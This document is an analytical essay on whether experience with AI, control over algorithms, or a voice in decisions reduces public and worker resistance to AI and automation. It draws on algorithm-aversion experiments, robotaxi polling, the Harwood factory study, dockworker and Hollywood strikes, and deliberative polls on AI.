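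Using AI could improve people's opinions of it by too little to show up in national polls. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. If use explained the entire gap in opinion between users and non-users in NORC's figures, and each group had kept the opinions NORC recorded in August, this change would have raised the share expecting AI to improve society from about 34% to 38%. A modest amount of bad news could cancel out a four-point rise. The actual share was 37% in both August and November.

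### Experiments with algorithms that people could adjust

Experiments can avoid the selection effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) describes one that the same researchers published in 2015. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, and had to choose between relying on an algorithm and on human judgement. Most of those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much less likely to do so, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". Experience with the algorithm had made people less willing to use it, which is the opposite of what the surveys seem to suggest.

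In their 2018 paper, they tested whether some control over the algorithm would help. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentiles of 20 American high-school students on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of those who took the test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, and could choose to rely on a statistical model that used the same facts. They knew that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was no more than 5 percentiles, and a dollar less for every further 5 percentiles.

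Most participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model for all 20 students or rely entirely on their own judgement. They were randomly assigned to groups that differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. A second study repeated the task online with 816 people, smaller payments and tighter limits on changes.

| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
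| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Move each one by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Move each one by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 completely | 73% | not tested |

Letting people adjust a forecast slightly was nearly as effective as letting them adjust it much more. A change of 2 percentiles can barely reduce a typical error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some part in the forecast more than they wanted to correct it. Those who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average.

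Another group in the first study saw the model's forecasts and could change them as much as they liked. The table gives no percentage for this group because they did not have to choose whether to use the model. On average, they changed its forecasts by about 8 percentiles. People who could adjust the forecasts, freely or within a limit, were more accurate than those who could not, because so many people in the group that couldn't adjust them had rejected the model.

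The third study tested whether the effect would last after people had used the model. In a first round of ten forecasts, some of the 818 participants had to accept the model's answers, while others could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or by any amount. Those who had to accept the answers were less satisfied with the process than the other two groups, which were about equally satisfied. All participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its answers. Having had control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. However, the people who were forced to accept the model's answers had made no forecasts of their own, so they did not learn how bad their own judgement was.

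These results are about the people who operate an algorithm. If a university used the same model to choose its students, an admissions officer could adjust the forecasts but the applicants could not. The experiments provide no evidence that the officer's control would make the applicants feel better. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for control is not specific to algorithms.

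### How well the adjustment effect has held up

The basic result has mostly replicated. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. About 51% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 74% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. Showing people how the model reached its predictions had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

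*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a German working paper from 2021, also replicated the effect of letting people adjust an algorithm's output. Letting them influence what went into the algorithm had a much smaller effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found that choosing the inputs did not help, but choosing which type of algorithm to train did. They only partly replicated the original effect and warned of problems with reproducibility.

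People appear much less averse to algorithms when the alternative is another person rather than their own judgement. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the maths-test task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, who chose between a model and an equally accurate person. They picked the model 66% of the time even when they could not change the answer, and being able to change it raised this by only 7 percentage points. Many people in the American experiments may therefore have been attached to their own judgement rather than hostile to the algorithm. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, also found very little algorithm aversion in two experiments on managerial forecasting.

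Giving people control also has drawbacks. The Swiss participants were more confident in their predictions when they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were least likely to correct the recommendations with the largest errors. An employer could make staff comfortable with a bad system by letting them adjust its output.

All these experiments used models that make numerical forecasts or recommendations. It is less clear how the result applies to generative AI, whose text or images users can normally rewrite or throw away. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote with an AI tool. Participants generally felt in control and spoke of adapting the text to their own taste and voice, but they were almost always dissatisfied with the AI's drafts. Since all of them were free to edit,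 the experiment doesn't show whether that freedom made them like the tool more. Chatbot users already have far more control than the people who could move a forecast by 2 percentiles, but the spread of chatbots has not made national opinion positive.

### Do people who understand AI like it more?

Using AI might make people more accepting of it because they learn how it works. In four surveys reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), about two-thirds to three-quarters of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives of a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

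The paper's seven studies found the reverse, that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it, submitted as written). A student with ten more correct answers than another gave a rating about half a point lower on average. More than 40% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the result. In a comparison of 27 countries, the public was more receptive to AI products where fewer people had AI skills, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in development.

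Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program can predict whether a joke is funny may feel awe when it does, while an expert sees pattern-matching. This explanation fits their finding that, for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

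In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, but they also thought it less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Fear of AI seems closer to backlash than unwillingness to use it does. Teaching people about AI might therefore reduce backlash, but it might also reduce demand, which would be bad for companies that hope to win customers by explaining their products. None of these studies taught participants about AI, so they cannot show that teaching would have either effect.

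The findings on use are also hard to reconcile with national surveys. In one of the seven studies, which surveyed 401 online workers, those who scored lower on an AI test reported using AI tools more often. But NORC found that 78% of Americans with a degree used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those with no more than a high-school education. Graduates also trusted the information it gave more. Both results could be right, because schooling is not the same as knowledge of AI, and people who do online surveys for money may not be typical AI users.

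### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are a useful test because even people who don't use them encounter them in the street. Kothari, writing for the car website InsideEVs, reported that Waymo, the largest American service, was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week. Most Americans have never taken one. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else.

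Some of that gap must be selection, because people who fear driverless cars are less likely to ride in them. But even if the rides caused the whole gap, there were so few riders in February 2026 that the rides would have raised the national share of comfortable people by less than two percentage points. Overall, 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable.

GrowSF, an advocacy group, reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) that strong opposition to driverless cars among San Francisco voters had fallen from 35% to 16% as Waymo's service grew, and that two-thirds of voters now supported them. GrowSF credits the cars' safety and reliability. That is plausible, but other causes are hard to rule out without a similar city that had no robotaxis for comparison. If GrowSF's explanation is right, it weakens the claim that people need a stake to become less hostile, because some of the voters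 who changed their minds may never have ridden in a Waymo and may simply have got used to seeing the cars drive past.

In August 2026, Waymo was still preparing to carry passengers without a driver in Denver. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 58% of voters there who had not ridden in an autonomous taxi said they were unlikely to, and 32% said they probably would. Repeating the poll after a year of service would be more informative than comparing it with San Francisco, where the pollsters asked a different question of a very different public.

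Getting used to driverless cars does not settle every objection, because a pleasant ride would not address concerns about job losses or local control. Readers who wrote in for Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still complained about the cars' driving, data privacy and lost jobs, though they are not a random sample. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) reports that about 85% of Americans expect widespread use of driverless cars to cost jobs. In San Diego, the transit board filed a protest with the state regulator to get some local control over Waymo's operations.

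Attitudes to robotaxis also differ from attitudes to AI in general. A San Francisco Chronicle poll, described in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, found that people over 65 were less open to driverless cars than younger people. Young adults, however, are more negative than older people about AI's effect on society.

None of the polls above randomly assigned people to receive rides or AI tools before asking what they thought of AI in general. The forecasting experiments randomly assigned experience, but their sessions were short, and they measured whether people would rely on a forecast, not whether they approved of AI.

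### Liking a tool and approving of its effect on society

People can find a tool useful and still think it harms society. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. But just 16% expected AI to be good for society. Even if everyone in that 16% had also said chatbots helped their productivity, nearly half of the people who reported that help would not have expected society to benefit.

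In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, heavy users of AI thought better of it than light users did in some respects but not in others. Heavy users were those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users were those who had used it a few times at most.

| Share expecting AI to have a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
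| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The country overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are much less worried about education, perhaps because they have learned something from a chatbot. They learn little about what will happen to other people's jobs or their own data by using one. They are slightly more hopeful about jobs than the table suggests, since 16% expected a positive effect, compared with 7% of non-users, who were more often unsure. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users.

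Data centres have drawn some of the most organised opposition to AI, and heavy users of AI were almost as likely as non-users to oppose new ones in their own area. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition rose from 53% to 64% among non-users and from 48% to 60% among heavy users.

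## Does a say in how machines are introduced reduce resistance at work?

An employer who will not share the savings from a machine can still ask staff about it before buying it. Asking costs little money, and it should make staff more willing to accept the machine if they care about how managers reach a decision as well as about the result. Psychologists use the term "procedural fairness" for how fair people think a process was, whether or not they like the result.

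Giving people a say could help by getting them a better result or by showing them that those in charge take them seriously. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested these effects separately by giving 179 students a task and a target for how much of it to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling some control over the target explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

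Work by the psychologist Robert Folger suggests that listening politely to workers and then doing what managers had always planned is a risky way to reduce resistance. In the late 1970s, Folger and colleagues found both the usual benefit of having a say, which they named the "fair process effect", and an opposite "frustration effect". People who have a say and then get a poor result can be more resentful than people who had no say, especially if others tell them the result is unfair. They know their objection was heard and ignored, while people who never spoke can still suppose that the managers didn't know.

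Fair procedures also seem to improve people's opinion of their boss more than their opinion of the result. In a 1985 study by Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw, the fairness of what people received explained almost twice as much of the variation in their satisfaction with it as the fairness of the procedure did. If a hospital consults its nurses about note-writing software, they may trust their managers more but still dislike the software as much as before.

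The students in the target experiment had very little to lose. Workers facing a new machine may lose pay, status or their jobs, so factory experiments are more useful.

### The pyjama factory

The most famous of these took place in 1947 at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Harwood often moved workers to new tasks, which they disliked, partly because they were paid by the piece and were slower at unfamiliar work. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, published the experiment in 1948 as *Overcoming Resistance to Change*. Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, stresses that Coch and French attributed resistance to the circumstances of a change, not to the individual worker. If they were right, a manager could reduce resistance by changing those circumstances.

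The changes to the work were minor, such as putting folded pyjamas into a box instead of onto a flat piece of cardboard, but each came with a new piece rate. *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) describes how managers introduced the changes to each group. Managers called 18 pressers into the office, told them that competition made the change necessary, and let them ask questions. A group of 13 folders got a fuller explanation and chose representatives, who helped to design the new job and set the rate. In two smaller groups, every worker helped to do this.

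| Part in the change | Number of workers | Output after the change | Quits in the first 40 days | Hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | Fell by about a third and stayed low for a month | 3 | Grievances about the rate, hostility to the supervisor, deliberate slow working |
| Through representatives | 13 | Back to its old level in about two weeks | 0 | One incident |
| Everyone took part | 8 and 7 | Recovered faster, then rose about 15% above its old level | 0 | None recorded |

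Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019) reports the fall of a third. The rise of 15% comes from French's later summary, which Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen quote.

Coch and French broke up the group of pressers after 32 days and scattered its members around the factory. Two and a half months later, they brought the 13 who remained back together for another pressing job of similar difficulty, and this time let all of them take part in planning it. The group quickly reached the required output. This makes it harder to argue that the pressers were simply difficult people, though that remains possible because the angriest had probably left by then and the others had spent weeks apart.

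### How much of the Harwood result survives

Only three of the 46 workers quit, all of them from the group of 18. If their reasons had nothing to do with the experiment, the chance of all three coming from that group would have been about one in twenty. The three also worked side by side, so one departure may have encouraged the next.

The pressers were also an odd choice for the comparison. They did a different job from the folders and worked in a larger group. According to Desmond and Wilson, Kurt Lewin, the psychologist whose ideas inspired the research, had already singled them out as a close-knit group that held output down to 50 units a day and picked on a member who produced more. Such a group would probably have limited its output again after a change in its pay, however the managers announced it.

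Bartlem and Locke (1981) went further, arguing that the groups differed in so many ways that participation need not have caused the results. The workers' view of the new piece rate could explain them instead. Workers who had helped to set the rate had reason to think it fair, while the pressers thought theirs unfair and filed grievances, although a check found it slightly generous. Participation may still have mattered by making the rate seem fair, but this explanation suggests that an employer who consulted staff about everything except pay would get a much weaker effect.

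The managers also told the groups different things. They spoke to the pressers only generally about competition, but they showed the participating groups two similar garments and explained that one had sold for twice as much the year before. Desmond and Wilson doubt that this was representative, because American consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. Pyjamas might have been an exception. A union official could have checked the managers' claim. The workers had voted in 1946 for a union to negotiate their piece rates, but its chief engineer, William Gomberg, later insisted that nobody had told the union about the experiment. Harwood's owner, Alfred Marrow, thought this improbable but confirmed that the company had not announced the research.

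Workers also walked out at about this time. Gomberg blamed tension over the rates, while Marrow called the walkout a quarrel within the union that involved a small group. The sociologist Michael Rose, whom Desmond and Wilson cite, wrote that many workers joined it, including some from the groups in the experiment. If Rose is right, the study's measures of hostility missed the largest act of resistance in the factory. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen also question the measures that Coch and French used, because workers may have kept quiet for fear that the researchers would report them to management, and a low quit rate can simply mean few other jobs nearby.

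French ran another experiment with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås in a Norwegian shoe factory. They compared groups of four workers who took part in decisions about a changeover with similar groups who did not. The participating groups produced no more than the others. Some of their members had a better opinion of management, mainly those who felt that they had real influence and that it was right for workers to have it. However, the workers had no part in setting production rates, which is the decision that should matter if Bartlem and Locke are right. Gomberg did not object to this experiment, since the union knew about it. Desmond and Wilson suspect that the later studies attracted less attention than the original because they were less successful.

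A much larger trial took place in a Chinese clothing factory in 2016. Researchers randomly split 65 sewing groups, with 1,752 workers, nearly all women, into two sets. For six weeks, 31 groups spent one 20-minute morning meeting a week discussing their work while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other 34 groups, the supervisor lectured as usual and an observer took notes, so that both sets of workers knew outsiders were watching.

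The workers who talked earned 10.6% more than the others during those six weeks, and since the factory paid entirely by the piece, they must have produced more. The difference lasted for nine weeks after the meetings stopped. In the first 12 weeks after the meetings, 15% of these workers quit, compared with 23% of those in the other groups. The workers who talked also felt more in control at work and were more likely to say that the factory respected them. Having a say apparently had these effects even though interviews beforehand had suggested that the workers were not particularly interested in having more of one.

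This is good evidence that a modest kind of voice reduces quits, and it makes the Harwood figures on quits more believable. But the factory wasn't introducing a machine or cutting pay rates at the time, and workers who found a faster way to sew kept the extra money. The experiment provides no evidence about how a discussion would go if it were about software that will halve the number of sewing jobs.

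### Consultation about AI

Evidence on AI itself comes mostly from surveys and interviews. In early 2022, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance. Its report, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, found that both groups were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions, though workers also worried about losing their jobs. Outcomes were better for workers whose employers consulted them.

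This may be a selection effect, because employers decide whether to consult. Managers may ask staff about software that removes a tedious chore but keep quiet when they are planning redundancies. The survey also predates ChatGPT. According to the OECD, a second round in 2026 covered more than 22,000 workers in 13 countries. It is a better guide to current AI because it is more recent, but its larger sample would not remove a selection effect.

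Interviews give a better idea of how consultation might work. *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (Milanez, 2023) draws on nearly 100 case studies of firms in eight countries. Where firms involved workers directly in developing and introducing AI, the workers became less anxious about losing their jobs and more willing to engage with the technology. This could be because they had learned that the system was less threatening than they had feared, as was the case in most of these firms. Few firms made anyone redundant because of AI, and those that needed fewer people generally moved staff elsewhere or didn't replace those who retired. Workers did report more intense work, the stress of learning new systems and worries about monitoring. The case studies also probably miss companies in bitter disputes, which would be unlikely to let researchers in.

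Milanez found that works councils in Austria and Germany influenced the design of AI systems. Employees elect these councils to represent them, and the councils have legal rights to information and consultation. German councils can also in effect veto some decisions, including the introduction of technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, they have been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI.

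Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, compared more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots, after adjusting for other differences between workplaces. They were also more likely to use software to analyse data.

This is evidence against the fear that workplaces with worker representatives will generally refuse new technology. It doesn't prove that representation makes workers like robots. Representatives often win higher pay, which gives employers more reason to automate, and the study measured which machines workplaces used, not what workers thought of them.

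German data suggest that the type of work matters. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that workplaces with a works council had slightly less digital technology overall, but more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. One would expect this if councils welcomed machines that reduced physical strain and were more doubtful about others. If so, councils help to sort good machines from bad ones, which would fit Bauer's comparison of resistance with pain.

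Most of these arrangements give workers limited power. In *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the evidence on works councils and on laws that reserve company board seats for workers, and concluded that neither is likely to shift much power. This may be why employers can tolerate works councils.

### Dockworkers on two coasts

Dockworkers have rarely had to rely on consultation, because a ship that cannot unload loses money every day. A union that controls the docks can therefore block a new machine or set a price for accepting it, and American dockworkers have done both.

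In the 1950s, union rules on the West Coast docks protected jobs by requiring unnecessary work. If a lorry brought cargo already stacked on a pallet, dockworkers might have to take it off and stack it again. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, came to think that the union would eventually lose the fight against machines and should give up its rules while employers would still pay it to do so. Members argued about this for three years.

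The result was the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960. Employers gained the right to bring in machines and cut unnecessary labour. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers and paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for early retirement, other benefits and guaranteed earnings. Union members approved the deal by about two to one.

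Resistance to machinery on these docks fell, and there was no coastwide strike for a decade. It is hard to credit this to giving workers a say, because the same agreement also gave them money and job security. Trade was also growing so fast that the union hardly needed the earnings guarantee. Having a say probably helped workers get the right terms. After arguing for three years about what its members feared most, the union knew to ask for protection against layoffs and a way for older men to leave with dignity. A management plan might well have offered a pay rise instead.

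The agreement covered some people much better than others. Dockworkers with only partial registration did the same work without the guarantees, and had almost no part in the bargain their own union had made. Shipping containers then changed the trade faster than the negotiators had expected, and employers could move the packing of containers to inland warehouses that used other workers. Container work was among the main issues in a strike that the union began in 1971, which kept members out for 134 days. The agreement did not create lasting goodwill toward machines either. In 2019, thousands of dockworkers and supporters protested against driverless cargo carriers at a terminal in Los Angeles, although a later contract had given employers the right to automate.

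East Coast dockworkers used their power to restrict automation. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days with an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years, but automation was still unsettled, and the union threatened to strike again in January. In December, President-elect Donald Trump backed the union and said the money automation saved was nowhere near the harm it did to workers. The union and employers reached a deal in January 2025 that bans fully automated equipment and attaches staffing guarantees to some other new machinery. Nearly 99% of voting members approved it.

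The dockworkers had an enormous say and used it to keep machines out, as the employers had feared. They had been hostile to automation for years, and the strike gave them the means to act on it. Having a say didn't obviously make them more hostile, and a survey taken before and after the strike might have found no change in opinion.

The East Coast strike also casts doubt on whether money would have secured agreement, because dockworkers there already shared in the gains from containers when they struck against automation. Employers have paid royalties on containers since the 1960s, originally to compensate for the work that containers destroyed, and dockworkers receive them as a yearly bonus. But the royalties depend on the amount of cargo, and a dockworker whose job goes to an automated crane stops receiving them. They therefore reward people for staying, unlike the West Coast fund of 1960,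 which paid people to leave. That may explain why the royalties did less to reconcile dockworkers to losing their jobs.

The two coasts differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. In 1960 the union's leader wanted a deal, and the work was dangerous and exhausting, so machines could make it safer and easier for the people who used them. By 2024 the machines at issue needed hardly any people. When workers have a strong say, the outcome probably depends more on what they expect from the technology, and expectations on the two coasts were nearly opposite.

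### Hollywood's writers and actors

American screenwriters went on strike on May 2, 2023, mostly over pay from streaming services and shrinking writing teams. The Writers Guild of America had also asked for limits on AI, but the studios at first offered little more than an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology. This would have let writers voice their concerns without giving them any power over decisions, and the offer seems to have made them angrier. Many concluded that the studios wanted to keep the option of using AI, and it became one of the most prominent issues of the 148-day strike.

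The final contract allows AI but restricts its use. AI cannot count as a writer, and studios must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it. In terms of the four kinds of stake, the writers used a collective voice to win individual control. About 99% of those who voted approved the contract.

Actors struck from July to November and won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent to create a digital copy of them and pay to use it. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, also won notice and a chance to bargain when a studio plans to use a synthetic performer, a computer-generated character that is not a copy of any particular actor. Only 78% of voting members approved the contract, and some of the most public critics said its AI terms were too weak. Both unions let their members vote, so the different results probably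 reflect what the contracts contained. Actors also have more to fear than writers, because a studio can scan an actor's face, while a writer can decline to use a chatbot.

The contracts ended the strikes, and writers and actors went back to work under rules that allowed some AI. This was a large reduction in backlash, since two unions with well over 100,000 members between them had been refusing to work, but it does not show that opinions of AI improved. Both unions continued to attack uses of AI that the contracts had left open. In December 2024 the Writers Guild urged the studios to sue technology companies that had trained AI on its members' scripts. When a production company promoted a synthetic "actress" called Tilly Norwood in September 2025, SAG-AFTRA responded that the character was "not an actor". Video-game performers, who work under a separate contract, went on strike over AI in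 July 2024 and stayed out for nearly a year before winning terms on consent and pay.

Hollywood's opposition thus became narrower and better organised. A writer who had feared in 2023 that a studio would offer them half the fee to tidy up a chatbot's script had a contract to rely on two years later, and could focus on who should pay for the training data. The dockworkers' case is different because they wanted some machines kept out altogether, whereas most writers' demands allowed a studio to use AI as long as the writer kept the credit, the fee and the right to say no.

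Both main contracts expired in 2026, the writers' in May and the actors' in June, and AI was again a subject of the talks. Before the talks began, SAG-AFTRA had floated a fee that studios would pay for using synthetic performers. The fee would give actors some of the money from a technology that competes with them. It would also discourage studios from using synthetic performers by making them more expensive, and an actor could support it for either reason.

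## Does taking part in public deliberation make people more favourable?

Unlike dockworkers and screenwriters, who had unions, most people who are uneasy about AI have nobody to bargain for them. One popular way to give them a voice is a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, describe groups of about 20 to several hundred people.

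A deliberative poll asks each participant the same questions before and after the discussions. This makes it more useful for finding out whether taking part changes opinions than mini-publics that end with joint recommendations, such as citizens' juries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs one. The organisers recruit a sample of the public and survey it. They prepare a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee checks. Over a weekend, participants repeatedly discuss the proposals in small groups and put agreed questions to a panel of experts with competing views. When the discussions are online, software manages the queue to speak, prompts people who have said nothing and intervenes when someone is rude. Finally, the participants answer the questionnaire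 again, and so does a control group that did not attend.

### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It sponsored a much larger and looser exercise, a national debate called GM Nation?, and promised to take the findings into account. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* says the first GM products had reached British shops in the mid-1990s without much controversy, but public concern then grew. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the debate's official aims, which included telling ministers what people thought "particularly at the grass roots level".

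Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and more than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers knew that people with strong views were the most likely to attend, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and then met again.

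The 77 participants became more willing to accept that GM might help medicine and poor countries, but they became more worried about almost all the risks, especially long-term effects on health. The organisers concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with GM.

In *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006) and related work, the official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, doubted that the people at the open meetings were typical of the public. A separate survey for the evaluation found more opponents of GM food than supporters, but also a large group in the middle that had barely shown up in the questionnaires. The small groups are better evidence about the effect of learning, but they included only 77 people and had no control group, and newspapers were covering GM heavily that summer. The evaluators still judged that the debate had produced wide interest and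 considered discussion.

In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. The debate had not won the public over, and its effect on the decision is hard to judge.

### Deliberative polls on AI

A better-controlled deliberation on AI took place in Norway in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked whether public agencies should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, whom to call to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and which prisoners get parole. The study had 118 participants and a control group of 89. The table shows their average support on a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very strong support), using figures from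 the study's statistical supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Control group before | Control group after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Support rose by nearly a point among participants and hardly changed in the control group. On the parole question, participants moved from slightly against to slightly in favour. This is fairly strong evidence that the event changed their opinions, but they were an unusual group. The researchers randomly selected 24,001 Norwegians, and only 207 joined the study. Of these, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of everyone selected.

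Participants read a briefing, talked to one another and questioned experts, so it is also unclear which of these changed their minds. Most of the change may have come from information and argument. In another experiment, people discussed political questions, including some from Stanford's deliberative polls, with AI chatbots. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of people who attended the polls, even though talking to a chatbot gave them no say in any decision.

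Norwegians became more favourable to AI, whereas the British small groups had become more opposed to GM, possibly because the topics and settings differed. The Norwegians discussed specific jobs that public agencies might give to AI, in a country where trust in the state is unusually high. GM Nation? asked whether private companies should be allowed to bring a whole technology into the countryside. If that is the reason, the choice of topic may affect the result as much as deliberation does.

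Meta has sponsored a series of these polls with the Stanford lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave, with 1,108 people in control groups. A year later, nearly 900 people in five other countries discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. That forum had 1,033 controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has published the share of participants in all three forums who thought AI had positive impacts on their lives.

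| Forum | Country | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

All ten samples became more favourable, though South Africa's barely changed. The comparison includes no control groups, but opinion is unlikely to have risen by itself during every event. Even so, American participants in 2025 were less favourable after deliberating than those in 2023 were beforehand.

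Having a voice may have had less effect than these figures suggest. In 2023 the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two questionnaires, so some may have warmed to AI because they had just tried it. An AI company had also hosted the participants for a weekend, which might have made their second answers a little kinder. The question was about their own lives, and in national polls Americans are gloomier about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them personally.

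### More favourable and more demanding

Participants also became stricter about how companies should use AI. One proposal in 2023 was that chatbots should use a user's past conversations without telling the user. American participants' support fell by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.37 points in the control group, so the forum itself probably accounts for about 0.6 points of the fall.

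American participants became about half a point more favourable, relative to the control group, to chatbots using past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. The results were similar in Brazil and Spain.

Most American opinions changed much less. Chang and colleagues compared changes among participants and the control group on about three dozen proposals. They found four statistically significant differences in the United States, where chance alone would produce about two, and eleven in Spain. The American comparison is also open to selection effects, because the lab compared the control group only with the 393 people who came, out of the 968 it invited.

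In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants wanted more rules and more personal control. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%. Opposition to having no rules for using the glasses in public rose from 48% to about 65%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. But participants also became slightly more likely to think the glasses would help them in daily life.

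Some apparent changes of mind were people forming an opinion for the first time. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59% to 68%, but opposition fell by only one point, while the share with no answer fell from 11% to 2%. The average rating did not change significantly. First-time opinions could also explain part of the rise in the share who thought AI was good for their own lives.

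Participants also didn't learn much about how AI works. The share who could define a "hallucination", a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, rose from 38% to 55%, but only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, barely more than before. Better technical understanding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they became more favourable.

In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on AI agents, which had 503 participants from the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before finishing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to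 know when they were dealing with an agent. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

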